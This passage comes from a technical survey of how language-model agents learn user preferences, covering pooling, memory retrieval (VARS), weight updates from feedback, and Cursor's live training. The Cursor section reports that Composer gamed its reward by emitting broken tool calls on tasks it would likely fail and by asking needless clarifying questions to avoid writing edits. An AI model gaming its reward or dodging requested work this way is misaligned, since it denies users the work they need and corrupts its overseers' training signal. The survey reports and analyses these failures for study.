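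Using the population's average preferences, without asking any questions, scored 75.5 on average. The five questions therefore added only about five points to this baseline. The trained questioner did worse than asking nothing because it followed a nearly fixed routine. On one medical problem, it asked eight users with entirely different preferences the same first three questions, none about anything those users cared about.

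When the researchers removed the learned links between preferences, asking more questions barely improved on the population average. Choosing each question based on earlier answers, instead of at random, reduced the number of questions needed by about one. Most of CAPE's advantage therefore comes from knowing how preferences combine, which a designer needs many complete profiles to learn. The simulated users also answered in line with their profiles, while a real student may ask for rigour and then skip the proofs.

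### Asking a language model to guess

A new service has no profiles to learn from, but its designer can describe the user to a language model and ask what such a person would prefer. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) tested this on seven datasets of real people's choices about travel, cars, beer and credit cards.

The prompt described a rail traveller in Switzerland, with details such as age, income and the purpose of the trip. The model estimated quantities such as how many francs the traveller would pay to save an hour. The researchers' program turned each estimate into a preference weight. For example, if the traveller would pay 30 francs to save an hour, one minute of travel counts half as much as one franc. The starting belief was centred on these weights, and a Bayesian learner revised it after each observed choice.

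Before the first choice, this belief predicted people's decisions more accurately than a neutral one on all seven datasets, by 5 to 40 percentage points. The 40-point gain, for trips in London, falls to about 37 points when measured against random guessing, which did better there than the neutral belief.

A small survey would have been as useful as the language model's guess. On a measure that penalises confident mistakes, the guess matched data from roughly 6 to 40 earlier users. On plain accuracy, it matched data from at most about six, except in the beer data. The user's own behaviour also quickly became more informative than the guess. On three datasets, a single observed choice closed the accuracy gap between the two starting beliefs.

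The personal details helped surprisingly little. On four of the seven datasets, the guess was slightly more accurate when the prompt described only the task. The clearest exception was the London trips, where personal details, including whether the person had a driving licence and a car in the household, raised accuracy from 46.8% to 61.9%. Facts that limit a person's options may be more useful than a demographic sketch, so a persona such as "anxious first-year student" could help a tutor less than its designer expects.

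When asked for a plausible range around each quantity, the model also gave ranges that were far too narrow. Arcanjo and colleagues had to widen them about 16-fold before the learner could learn from choices as fast as it did with a simple fixed spread. They also cite work that used preferences generated by a language model as a bandit's starting data, and a follow-up that found this does harm when those preferences don't match the users'.

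### Borrowing from earlier users

Once a service has users, it can use their data to set a starting belief about a new user's preferences. Partial pooling estimates a user's preferences from both their own data and the population's, weighting each source by how informative it is.

Let $\theta$ be the average reward a new student would give to step-by-step answers, with 0 as neutral. Across earlier students, $\theta$ has mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$. The new student has given $n$ rewards that average $\bar r$, and each reward has noise variance $\sigma^2$. If both distributions are Gaussian, the plausibility of a value $\theta$ is proportional to

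$$\exp\left[-\frac{(\theta-\mu)^2}{2\tau^2}-\frac{n(\bar r-\theta)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right].$$

This is highest where the derivative of the exponent is zero:

$$\frac{\mu-\theta}{\tau^2}+\frac{n(\bar r-\theta)}{\sigma^2}=0.$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the estimate

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\mu/\tau^2+n\bar r/\sigma^2}{1/\tau^2+n/\sigma^2}.$$

The estimate for a student averages the population's mean and the student's own mean, weighting each by the inverse of its variance.

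Suppose the population mean is 0.2 with variance 0.25, and the student's first four rewards average 0.8 with noise variance 1. The population's precision is $1/0.25=4$ and the student's is $4/1=4$, so

$$\hat\theta=\frac{4\times0.2+4\times0.8}{4+4}=0.5.$$

Here the population average has the same weight as four of the student's rewards, so its influence fades as the student gives more rewards. If the student's average stays at 0.8, the estimate is 0.32 after one reward, 0.50 after four, 0.65 after 12 and 0.74 after 36.

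Averaged over all students, pooling after four rewards halves the mean squared error of the estimate, from 0.25 to 0.125. But if a student's true $\theta$ is more than about 0.87 from the population mean, an estimate from their own four rewards alone would be more accurate on average. Under these assumptions, this applies to about 8% of students.

The harm is greater when the agent underestimates how much people differ. Suppose a student dislikes step-by-step answers and gives them an average reward of −0.4. With a population variance of 0.25, the tutor's estimate falls to zero after about two rewards. With a variance of 0.05, it takes about ten, and until then the tutor acts as if the student likes the format. A language model's narrow ranges cause the same problem. If a range is 16 times too narrow, the variance is 256 times too small, and the guess counts for 256 times as much as it should.

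### Partial pooling in a walking app

Tomkins, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *IntelligentPooling*, applied this idea to a phone app that decides when to suggest a short walk. Each person has a vector of weights

$$w_i=w_{\text{pop}}+u_i,$$

where $w_{\text{pop}}$ is common to everyone and $u_i$ is that person's departure from it. The algorithm repeatedly re-estimates from the data how much $u_i$ varies between people. If everyone responds alike, that variance shrinks towards zero and all users get nearly the same estimate. If people differ widely, each person's own data counts for more. The algorithm then decides whether to send a suggestion by Thompson sampling.

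The researchers first tested IntelligentPooling on simulated users modelled on a six-week trial with 41 inactive adults. In one simulated population, a walking suggestion was the better choice in 75% of situations for half of the users and in 25% for the others. A single shared policy sent suggestions 49% and 46% of the time, so it treated the two groups almost alike. Separate learners for each user sent them 65% and 49% of the time. IntelligentPooling separated the groups better, at 59% and 36%, though still well short of the ideal. When all the simulated users responded alike, the shared policy did very well.

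The field test was part of HeartSteps v2, a 90-day trial for people with mildly raised blood pressure. The algorithm ran for ten participants and also learned from ten who had joined earlier. The trial allowed up to 450 decisions per person, but only about 23% of those occasions were usable because people were often already active or out of contact. With so little data, the researchers let only two weights differ between people, one for their usual step count and one for their response to suggestions.

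Tomkins and colleagues later fitted separate learners to the same data. Those learners' estimates barely moved from their starting values, while the pooled estimates changed considerably. This is evidence that pooling made learning faster, but not that it made the estimates more accurate. In the pooled model, suggestions also seemed to help one participant but do little for another in the same situation. A fully shared policy might have sent the second participant too many suggestions.

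People walked more in the half hour after a suggestion than when the app sent none. The algorithm chose when to send suggestions, so this difference doesn't measure their effect. The trial showed that partial pooling can run live with real people on sparse data, but no group used a different algorithm, so it remains unknown whether partial pooling worked better for them than the alternatives.

### CODuel and its simulated students

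In October 2026, Puech and colleagues applied the approach to a language-model tutor. Their benchmark, TutorDuel, gives the tutor six personas: the cheat-sheet, the step-by-step coach, one that proves its claims, one that works through examples, one that asks leading questions and one that explains by analogy. Students arrive one after another, ask 24 questions each and don't return. The questions cover four topics and ask for definitions, computations or reasons. For every question, the tutor shows answers from two personas, and the student picks one.

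Regret counts both answers. If $U(a)$ is the value of persona $a$'s answer to this student and $a^*$ is the best persona, the regret of one question is

$$2U(a^*)-U(a_1)-U(a_2).$$

Suppose the three best answers have values of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.6. Showing the first and third gives a regret of 0.4. Even a perfect tutor would have a regret of 0.1, because it must show two different answers. The researchers subtract this unavoidable part and call the remainder excess regret. A method's score is the percentage by which it reduces excess regret compared with showing random pairs.

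A language model simulates every student by reading a written profile and choosing between answers as that student would. To check the model, two of the researchers made the same choices for 204 pairs of answers. The model agreed with one researcher on 74.0% of the pairs and with the other on 73.0%, while the researchers agreed with each other on 69.6%. The model also made the same choice on 119 of the 142 pairs where the researchers agreed. So it interprets a profile about as well as a careful reader does, although one of the two researchers had written the profiles. Real students might still choose differently from the simulated ones.

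The researchers' learner, CODuel, describes each student with seven numbers. Six record how much the student likes each persona. The seventh records how closely the student's choices follow the ratings of another model, which judges from the question alone which styles would suit it. After $n$ completed sessions, CODuel's starting belief about the next student is a mixture:

$$\lambda_n\,\mathcal N(0,v_0I)+(1-\lambda_n)\sum_k \pi_k\,\mathcal N(\mu_k,\Sigma_k).$$

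Each $\mathcal N(\mu_k,\Sigma_k)$ is a cluster of similar students, with its own centre and spread, and $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share. The broad first term allows for a new student unlike any earlier one. Its weight $\lambda_n$ is at least $20/(20+n)$, which is one half after 20 students and about 5% after 350.

The student's choices then update the probability of each cluster. Suppose two clusters are equally likely, and students in the first choose a proof over a worked example 80% of the time, compared with 30% in the second. If the new student picks the proof, the probability of the first cluster rises to $0.8/(0.8+0.3)$, or 73%. Choosing a proof again raises it to 88%. Within each cluster, the estimate also moves from the cluster's centre towards the student's own choices, as in partial pooling.

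Alongside the population-based learner, which uses this belief, CODuel runs a second learner that ignores all earlier students. Both learners predict each choice. CODuel uses the population-based learner only after at least eight sessions, and only while that learner's predictions have been better on average.

The researchers tested CODuel on three sets of 350 arrivals, using students and topics not used to design it. In one set, each arrival had one of eight hand-written profiles. In another, every student had a different combination of traits, such as preferred length and tone. In the last, each student also had two personal quirks, such as a dislike of numbered lists.

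| Method | Eight profiles | Combined traits | Traits and quirks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each student learned separately | 30 | 27 | 28 |
| Best competing method | 33 | 38 | 38 |
| CODuel | 48 | 44 | 46 |
| Best single pair per student, chosen in hindsight | 76 | 66 | 68 |
| Per-user oracle | 85 | 81 | 82 |

The per-user oracle uses the same seven numbers but sets them in hindsight to minimise each student's regret, so it has nothing to learn. CODuel reaches 54% to 57% of the oracle's score. More than half of the remaining gap would disappear if the tutor were given one good pair of personas for each student. The main difficulty is therefore still finding out what a new person likes. CODuel also came first when a different language model simulated the students, with scores of 53 to 59.

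Students who arrived early gained the least from CODuel. Compared with learning each student separately, it reduced excess regret by 14% to 16% for the first quarter of students to arrive and by 27% to 31% for the last quarter. Later users of such a service benefit from the data that earlier users supply.

The clusters mattered less than the spread around them. Replacing the mixture with a single Gaussian whose spread CODuel learned from the data raised excess regret by 7% for the eight profiles but lowered it by about 2% in the other two sets. Replacing it with one narrow cluster raised excess regret by 30%, 9% and 12% in the three sets. The narrow cluster has the same problem as an underestimated $\tau^2$, so a population model has to learn how much people differ as well as what they are like on average.

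### When earlier users are a poor guide

Two competing methods that learned the population's mean did worse on the eight profiles than learning each student separately, scoring 23 against 30. Puech and colleagues suggest that these methods pulled students towards an average that fitted them poorly. With the combined traits, one of the two scored 37 against 27 for separate learning, so whether this kind of pooling helps can depend on the population.

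CODuel's benefits were uneven too. It scored 61 for a humanities graduate who liked to be asked questions, but only 29 for a student retaking a failed course. CoLSTIM, a competing method that learns each student separately, scored 45 and 25 for the same profiles. None of the eight profiles did worse under CODuel than under CoLSTIM, but learning from other students added little for the student retaking the course.

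The researchers also tested populations in which users' preferences had no common pattern. In one, a numerical simulator drew each user's preferences at random around zero. In the other, they shuffled the persona labels separately for each student, so that one student's taste for proofs might correspond to another's taste for analogies. In both tests, CODuel's excess regret stayed within 1% of the excess regret from learning each user separately. In the simulator, this depended on the check that compares the two learners' predictions. Compared with separate learning, excess regret was 13% higher for CODuel without the check and 48% to 207% higher for competing methods that shared data between users. With the shuffled labels, the check made no clear difference.

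That check protects unusual students less well because it averages over completed sessions. It lets CODuel rely on earlier students whenever they are a good guide to most of the others. For a student unlike all of them, CODuel still starts by assuming the majority's preferences, and only the broad term in the mixture and the student's own choices can correct that assumption.

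## Updating memory retrieval or the language model itself

CODuel can discover that a student likes the step-by-step coach, but it can only choose among six personas its designers wrote in advance. A student may want something none of them offers, such as a tutor that names the rule it uses at every step of an integral. An agent can adapt to such a preference by saving it as a note and learning when to show that note to the language model. Another option is to train the language model itself, with either a separate version for each user or one version for everyone.

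### What each kind of storage costs

Keeping a small vector for each user alongside a frozen language model uses the fewest resources. A vector of 256 numbers takes about one kilobyte, so vectors for a million users would take about a gigabyte. The language model keeps all its existing abilities because its weights never change, and setting a user's vector to zero undoes everything learned from that user's feedback. Each vector affects only its own user's replies, so one person's feedback doesn't influence another's conversation. However, a vector can only steer the model towards things it could already do when prompted.

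Separate weights for each user can store much more. A model with 4 billion weights takes about 8 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so copies for a million users would take 8 million gigabytes. An adapter reduces this storage by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. In the common low-rank form, the change to a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers is the product of two thin matrices, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096. Together these hold 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The server still has to train an adapter for every user and load the right one for every request.

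Per-user training can also cause forgetting, in which a model loses older abilities while it learns new ones. Deleting the adapter restores the original model, but undoing only a week of bad updates requires a copy of the adapter saved before that week. There is little direct evidence about adapters that learn online from a single person, so support for them comes mostly from experiments that trained whole models.

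When all users share one set of model weights, only one copy is needed, and every user's feedback helps to train it. But one person's corrections then change the replies that others receive, and a model that memorises its training text could repeat private details to other users. Mistakes are also harder to reverse, because restoring an earlier version discards everyone's feedback since then, and there is no simple way to remove one user's contribution.

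### VARS: learning which notes to retrieve

*User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) presents VARS, which keeps the language model frozen and learns vectors for each user. A small model reads the latest messages and records each preference it finds as a card with a condition and an action. One card might say that when a problem involves calculus, the agent should state the rule it applies. On a test set, the small model caught 97.5% of the preferences, but only 37.7% of what it extracted was correct. The memory therefore collects many doubtful cards, which the retrieval step has to keep out of the prompt.

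Preferences that always apply, such as a choice of language, go straight into the prompt, up to a limit of ten. For the others, VARS finds the 64 cards that best match the user's question. A reranker, which is a model that judges relevance, gives each card $m$ a score $s_0(m)$. VARS adds a personal bonus to that score:

$$s(m)=s_0(m)+z_t^\top v_m,\qquad z_t=\beta_L z^{L}+\beta_S z_t^{S}.$$

Here $v_m$ is a list of 256 numbers that represents the message in which the user expressed the preference. The long-term vector $z^L$ carries over from one session to the next. The short-term vector $z^S$ starts every session at zero and shrinks by 10% each turn. The researchers set $\beta_L$ to 2 and $\beta_S$ to 5. The three cards with the highest scores go into the prompt.

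VARS computes the reward $\hat r_t$ from keywords in the user's next message. Words such as "incorrect" or "redo" count as −1, and words such as "thanks" or "continue" count for up to +1. VARS reduces the reward if the user has changed the subject, since the message is then weaker evidence about the last answer. Keyword matching is fast, but it misses complaints that don't use the listed words.

VARS compares each reward with a baseline $b$, a running average for that user:

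$$b\leftarrow 0.95\,b+0.05\,\hat r_t.$$

A student who thanks the tutor after every answer has a high baseline, so another thank-you changes the system little, while a complaint changes it more.

A complaint may be about an algebra mistake and have nothing to do with the cards, however. VARS handles this with an attribution gate $g_t$, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how far retrieval was responsible:

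$$A_t=g_t(\hat r_t-b).$$

The result $A_t$ is called the advantage. Suppose the student writes "that's incorrect, redo it", so the reward is −1, and the baseline is 0.2. If one of the retrieved cards closely matched the question, VARS assumes that the language model was at fault and sets the gate to 0.2. The advantage is

$$0.2\times(-1-0.2)=-0.24.$$

If no card resembled the question, VARS blames retrieval and sets the gate to 0.9, which gives

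$$0.9\times(-1-0.2)=-1.08.$$

The same complaint then has 4.5 times as much effect on the user's vectors. After positive rewards, the gate is 0.6 if a relevant card was present and 0.3 otherwise. These values are the researchers' guesses. The second case also has a weakness, because a poor match may mean that the memory contains no suitable card, which a change in ranking cannot fix.

The last step updates both vectors. VARS converts the scores into probabilities $\pi(m)$ that add up to 1, with higher scores getting higher probabilities. It then compares the average vector of the three chosen cards, $v_{\text{chosen}}$, with the average over all candidates, weighted by those probabilities:

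$$\Delta z^{L}=0.01\,A_t\Bigl(v_{\text{chosen}}-\sum_m\pi(m)v_m\Bigr),\qquad \Delta z^{S}=0.05\,A_t\Bigl(v_{\text{chosen}}-\sum_m\pi(m)v_m\Bigr).$$

This is a form of REINFORCE, which raises the probability of a choice if its reward was above the baseline and lowers it if the reward was below. The bracketed term is the direction in which the log-probability of the chosen cards rises fastest. A negative advantage moves the vectors the opposite way, so cards like the chosen ones score lower next time.

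Most of this adjustment is lost when the session ends, because it comes from the short-term vector. That vector has the larger step size and the larger weight in the score, so it supplies $0.25/0.27$, or about 93%, of the immediate change. VARS also always uses its three highest-scoring cards, so it never tests whether a lower-ranked one would help.

### What the VARS experiment found

Hao and colleagues tested VARS on 60 simulated users, who had an average of 43 preferences each about how an agent should present mathematics and code. Every user had 60 sessions with each system, making 3,600 sessions per system. A session timed out and counted as unsuccessful if the task was unfinished after ten turns. The researchers measured user effort by the number of tokens the user wrote.

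| System | Tasks solved | Timeouts | User tokens per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| VARS | 55.2% | 26.4% | 193.6 |
| Written reflection after each session | 54.4% | 28.8% | 207.5 |
| No memory | 54.3% | 29.2% | 232.9 |
| Full conversation history | 52.4% | 31.4% | 213.7 |
| Retrieved cards without user vectors | 52.0% | 44.3% | 188.4 |
| All cards in the prompt | 50.9% | 33.4% | 226.8 |

VARS significantly reduced timeouts (p = 0.046) and user effort (p = 0.021) compared with written reflections, the strongest alternative, but its gain in tasks solved was not significant (p = 0.276). These tests were one-sided. Two-sided tests would give p-values of about 0.09 for timeouts and 0.04 for effort, so the evidence for reduced effort is stronger. An agent with no memory solved nearly as many tasks as VARS, which suggests that knowing the user's preferences mainly saved the user from repeating them.

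The largest gap in the table is between VARS and the same system without user vectors, which timed out in 44.3% of sessions. Hao and colleagues credit the vectors with this improvement, but that is difficult to reconcile with the long-term vectors' average length of only 0.0033 after 60 sessions. If a card's vector has a length of about 1, a long-term vector of average length adds at most 0.007 to the card's score, equivalent to raising the reranker's probability that the card is relevant by less than 1% of its value. That could only reorder cards that were almost tied. The short-term vector may have had a larger effect, but it can't carry anything over from earlier sessions.

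A smaller experiment used GPT-4o-mini as the agent, with ten users and 15 sessions each. Timeouts fell from 14.0% without vectors to 10.7% with both vectors, a difference of five sessions out of 150. The success rate rose from 70.0% to 74.0%, or six sessions. Both results improved, but the differences are too small to establish whether the vectors help.

The learned vectors are also a poor guide to what users want, so the cards are a better place to see what VARS has stored about a person. Hao and colleagues compared the overlap in expressed preferences with the similarity of long-term vectors for every pair of users. The rank correlation was 0.040 (p = 0.093), where 1 would be perfect agreement. Pairs in the top quarter for overlap had more similar vectors than pairs in the bottom quarter (p = 0.021), but the difference was small, with average similarities of 0.012 and −0.027 on a scale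 from −1 to 1.

The researchers also replayed the logs from the smaller experiment with different settings. Turning the gate off made the long-term vectors more than five times as long and changed their direction considerably. Adding unreliable words to the list of complaints doubled their length and left them almost unrelated to the originals. The vectors therefore depend heavily on how the designer interprets a complaint, though these results don't show that the original settings were correct.

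The update takes almost no compute. The pipeline around it takes more, because each question also passes through an embedding model and a reranker, each with 8 billion weights. When a user asks for deletion, the cards have to be cleared too, because resetting the vectors leaves every written preference in place. Hao and colleagues recommend the same access controls and deletion rules for vectors and cards as for the conversations.

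### OpenClaw-RL: training the weights with votes and hints

OpenClaw-RL updates the language model's weights during use. It learns from a judge model's votes on replies and from short hints that the judge draws from users' corrections. Votes are available for nearly every reply, but each vote rates the whole reply as good or bad. Hints are rarer but can show which words to change.

To use a hint, the system takes the reply the model has already written and recalculates the probability of each token with the hint added to the prompt. The model with the hint acts as a teacher for the model without it. At each position, training considers the four tokens that the original model found most probable. For each such token $v$, the signal is

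$$A_v=w_v\,\mathrm{clip}\bigl(\log\pi_{\text{hint}}(v)-\log\pi(v),\,-1,\,1\bigr),$$

where $w_v$ is that token's share of the four tokens' total probability. The clip cuts off differences beyond −1 and 1, because Wang and colleagues found that some differences were extreme enough to destabilise training.

Suppose a student complains about bold text, and the judge writes the hint "use plain text without formatting". At the start of the answer, the original model gives a bold marker a probability of 0.5, a plain word 0.2, and two other tokens 0.1 each. With the hint, the bold marker's probability falls to 0.05 and the plain word's rises to 0.4. The log difference for the bold marker is −2.3, which the clip limits to −1. Its weight is $0.5/0.9=0.56$, so its signal is −0.56. For the plain word, the signal is $0.69\times0.22=0.15$. Training therefore makes bold text less likely at the point where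 the model used it, even when the prompt contains no hint.

The full training objective adds the two parts:

$$\mathcal L=w_{\text{vote}}\mathcal L_{\text{vote}}+w_{\text{hint}}\mathcal L_{\text{hint}}.$$

Both weights are 1 by default. Each part also limits how much one update can change a token's probability. If a message contains no useful correction, the update uses only the vote.

Wang and colleagues tested this on three simulated users. A student wanted homework answers that didn't look machine-written, with no bold text or numbered lists. A teaching assistant wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens, and a teacher wanted comments with warm phrases such as "well done!". The users never stated these preferences in their first message. The researchers counted how many sessions passed before the model's first reply satisfied the user in three sessions in a row. They trained one model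 for all three users and, separately, one model for each. They compared these models with Mem0 and Cognee, two systems that adapt through memory without changing the weights.

| Method | Sessions needed, users together | Sessions needed, users separately |
|---|---|---|
| Votes and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Votes only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

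Combining votes and hints clearly worked better than using either alone. But a separate model for each user learned no faster than a memory did, despite needing much more computation. The set-up used eight GPUs for a model with 4 billion weights, with four to train it, two to serve it to users, and two for the judge and related calculations. Trained weights have the advantage of adding nothing to the prompt, while a memory has to add its notes to every request.

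The shared model learned fastest, probably partly because it got more data. Training ran after every 16 usable replies, and three users produce those sooner than one. The three users' preferences were also compatible. Each user brought a different type of task, so the model could learn one style for homework, another for grading and another for comments without knowing who was asking. Shared weights alone couldn't distinguish two students with opposite tastes, because both would send the same kind of first message. In the FABLE experiment, where two profiles conflicted, pooled learning fitted users worse than separate learners did.

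Session identifiers let the server track which message belongs to which user, but every user's corrections still change the weights that serve everyone.

The quality of the hints also matters, because a poorly chosen hint can cancel the benefit of having one. The system normally writes three candidate hints and picks the one whose most probable tokens overlap most with the original model's. In a test with a larger model, this method took 12.5 sessions. Picking a hint at random took 16.1, slightly more than the 15.8 needed with votes alone.

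### Learning from the next message without a judge

A language model can often interpret a correction without a separate judge. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, put the user's next message directly into the prompt and check how it changes the model's view of the reply it has just written. If $x$ is the conversation, $o$ the user's next message and $y_i$ the $i$th token of the reply, the training signal is

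$$A_i=\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,o,y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}.$$

In one example, a user asks for a yes or no answer to whether water is wet. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that they wanted only one word. With the objection in the prompt, the model gives the extra words a lower probability, so their signal is negative and training makes them less likely. When the next message is unrelated to the reply, as when a user who had asked for an email then asked "What is 27\*4?", the probabilities hardly change and the model learns almost nothing.

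This is simpler than OpenClaw-RL, but it depends on the model's ability to understand the message. It also has no judge to decide whether a message contains anything worth learning.

To test personalisation, the researchers trained a model with 4 billion weights on a simulated user who preferred concise, casual and beginner-friendly summaries. A judge preferred its summaries to the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions, and more than 95% of the time after 200. These results matched or beat those of a model with the full preference description in its prompt. The same language model simulated the user and acted as the judge, so the trained model may have partly learned the judge's idea of a casual summary.

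The researchers also ran two tests of forgetting. In the first, the user's preference reversed after 250 interactions, and the model soon switched to the new style. In the second, they introduced three preferences one after another, with 500 interactions for each, and the model kept the earlier preferences as it learned the later ones. However, they had chosen compatible preferences and measured only style, so the test would not have detected a decline in other abilities, such as mathematics.

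The best evidence about how training affects a model's wider abilities comes from shared models trained on logs of real conversations. Kleine Buening and colleagues used 14,000 conversations that other researchers had selected because users gave feedback in them. An 8-billion-weight model improved on all five measures, which covered following instructions, creative writing, general knowledge, and maths and coding. A 4-billion-weight model improved more on a general test of its answers, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on difficult maths and coding questions. With conversations chosen at random, the larger model's gains shrank and its maths and coding score fell from 14.0% to 13.4%. Severe forgetting is therefore avoidable, but small losses occurred even with data from many people. One person's messages cover fewer subjects, so an operator who trains weights for each user should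 keep testing abilities that the user's recent messages haven't involved.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that, under idealised assumptions, the method increases the reward of the user who is talking. That is the aim of personalisation, but it also applies to users who want the model to break its safety rules. They acknowledge that the method can't distinguish a harmless preference from a deliberate attempt to steer the model. The resulting damage stays within one account if the updates are confined to a user vector, but could reach everyone if they change shared weights.

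### Training a shared model on recorded conversations

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* combines shared weights with a written description of each user. In its method, RLHI, a language model first summarises a user's past conversations as a persona, such as someone who likes numbers and concrete evidence. When that user criticised an answer, the model rewrites it using the criticism. Training then teaches the shared model to prefer the rewrite to the original when the persona is in the prompt. If a user gave no feedback, a second version generates 64 answers, and a reward model picks the ones that suit the persona best and worst. Both versions used a fixed collection of ChatGPT conversations.

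This stores differences between users as text that an operator can edit or delete, while the weights hold the general skill of following a persona. The model needed training to gain that skill. On a test of personalisation, adding personas raised the untrained model's win rate against the original ChatGPT answers only from 38.2% to 39.8%, but raised the win rate of the model trained on rewrites from 54.6% to 62.5%.

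About 70% of the improvement didn't require knowing what users had criticized. Without personas at test time, the untrained model won 32.5% of overall comparisons, a model trained on fresh answers written without sight of the criticism won 46.3%, and the model trained on rewrites guided by the criticism won 52.0%. Using the criticism thus added nearly six points. In a small human study, people preferred the RLHI model to the untrained one in 72.6% of comparisons.

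Using a reward model to remove poor rewrites also raised the gain on the user-based test from 2.5 points to 23.4. The researchers count messages that conflict with common expectations among the noise. This is reasonable for a shared model, but an unusual preference can look exactly like noise, and filtering it out leaves less data for personalisation.

Training on 1,268 users worked better than training on the same amount of data from ten users. Data from many users therefore seems useful for teaching a model how to adapt, even though only a user's own history can show what that person wants.

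*Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) also trained one shared model, on logs from a shopping assistant on the Chinese retail site JD.com. Its method, LOFA, has two stages. The first rewards the model for giving a high rank to the product the shopper eventually bought. The second uses shoppers' later messages, such as a complaint that the agent ignored a delivery deadline. As in OpenClaw-RL, the model acts as its own teacher, here with the complaint and an explanation of it in the prompt.

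Learning from purchases raised the share of sessions in which the model ranked the purchased product first from 26.8% to 41.1%. The share of replies that resolved the shopper's concern rose less, from about 54% to 57%. Adding the second stage raised the shares to 42.1% and 60.2%. The model thus learned different things from purchases and complaints, much as the model in OpenClaw-RL did from votes and hints. The improvement on complaints is less certain, because the language model that judged the replies had also identified and explained the complaints used in training.

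Despite its title, the study did not update the assistant while people were shopping. Its purchase data covered 7,001 sessions from 6,704 people, so most people appeared only once. LOFA could learn how shoppers usually react and use some personal detail from each shopper's profile, but the data gave it almost no way to track how one person's tastes changed.

### Training on live users at Cursor

The code editor Cursor provides the clearest account of a language model that learns from people as they use it. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit and can also show nothing. Jackson and colleagues explain the idea with a simplified reward: 0.75 if the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if they reject it and 0 if the model stays silent. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

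$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25.$$

A model that maximises this reward makes a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. This helps explain how Tab could make fewer suggestions and have a higher share of them accepted.

Like the VARS update, training uses a policy gradient method. Calculating the gradient requires suggestions from the current version of the model, so each time training changes the weights, Cursor has to release the new version and collect fresh reactions.

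In March 2026 Cursor described a similar loop for Composer, its coding agent. In each five-hour cycle, software in the editor records how programmers respond, and the company converts billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards. It then adjusts the weights, checks the new version for regressions with a set of coding tests, and releases it if the results are good. Even with fresh data, Jackson and colleagues found the reward so noisy that each update needed a large batch, which no individual user could supply.

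In Cursor's live comparison, users kept more of Composer 1.5's edits and sent fewer dissatisfied messages. These gains were only 2% to 3%, and Cursor published neither the original rates nor margins of error. They are still more persuasive than a similar result with simulated users, because real programmers decided whether to keep the code. Replies from Composer 1.5 also arrived 10.3% faster.

Composer also learned to game its reward in two ways. The first involved tool calls, which it has to issue in the correct format to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer began to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a negative reward. Suppose success earned 1, failure earned −1, and the model had a 30% chance of success. Trying would earn −0.4 on average, so it would be better to have the example discarded.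 Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

The earlier advice to leave out turns without evidence is thus safe only if the agent can't influence which turns lack evidence. If a tutor learned that vague answers get no reaction, it could avoid dislikes by being vague.

The second problem was that Composer learned to ask a clarifying question whenever an edit looked risky. Part of its reward depended on the quality of its edits, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Some questions are useful, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to keep asking never reversed, and the share of replies containing edits began to fall sharply. A similar design had worked in Tab, where a reward of zero for silence produced the restraint Cursor wanted, but it let Composer avoid writing the code users needed. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the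 reward until the rate of edits stabilised.

Reward hacking also occurs outside live training. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2, and again encountered unexpected reward hacking. Real users offer some protection, because an agent that avoids work annoys people who need the work done, but this only helps if the reward reflects their annoyance.

Cursor has also explored versions of Composer for particular organisations, a middle ground between one model for everybody and one for each person. Smaller groups would make personalisation easier but monitoring harder. A sudden fall in edits is easy to see across thousands of programmers, but in one person's twenty conversations it could be mistaken for a sign that the user enjoys answering questions.

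## Exploring on a real person

Cursor can spread the harm from a failed experiment over thousands of programmers. A tutor that learns about one student has to experiment on that student, who gets a worse answer whenever an experiment fails. But a tutor that never experiments can stay wrong about what helps the student for as long as the student uses it.

### How an unlucky start becomes permanent

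Suppose the tutor tries each format once and from then on uses the one with the higher average. Step-by-step answers succeed with probability 0.7 and short ones with probability 0.5. The chance that the first step-by-step answer fails and the first short one succeeds is

$$0.3\times0.5=0.15.$$

In those cases the average for step-by-step answers stays at 0, because the tutor never uses the format again. The average for short answers can fall, but never to 0, because it includes one success. The student therefore gets the worse format on the remaining 22 of 24 questions, which leads to 4.4 fewer successful answers on average than the better format would.

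Ties also leave some students with the worse format. Both first answers fail 15% of the time. If the tutor then picks at random until one format succeeds, short answers succeed first in 5 cases out of 12, which adds about 6 percentage points. When both first answers succeed, a later run of failures can still make the tutor drop the better format. In total, more than a fifth of students end up with the worse format, even though every signal in this example is accurate.

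### What each remedy costs

The simplest remedy is a fixed rate of random trials. If the tutor randomly uses the format that looks worse for one question in ten, a student with an unlucky start has a 90% chance of getting at least one more step-by-step answer in the remaining 22 questions. One success would raise that format's average to 0.5. A student whose tutor already favored the better format would get about two worse answers, losing 0.44 successes on average. Because the rate never falls, about 100 of the first 1,000 answers would be in the format that looks worse, even though the evidence against it would have been strong long before then.

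Choosing a format at random every time gives the most even evidence but loses the most successes. On average, half of the student's 24 answers would be in the worse format, which would lose 2.4 successes. Even then, the expected gap between the two formats' averages would only about equal its standard error.

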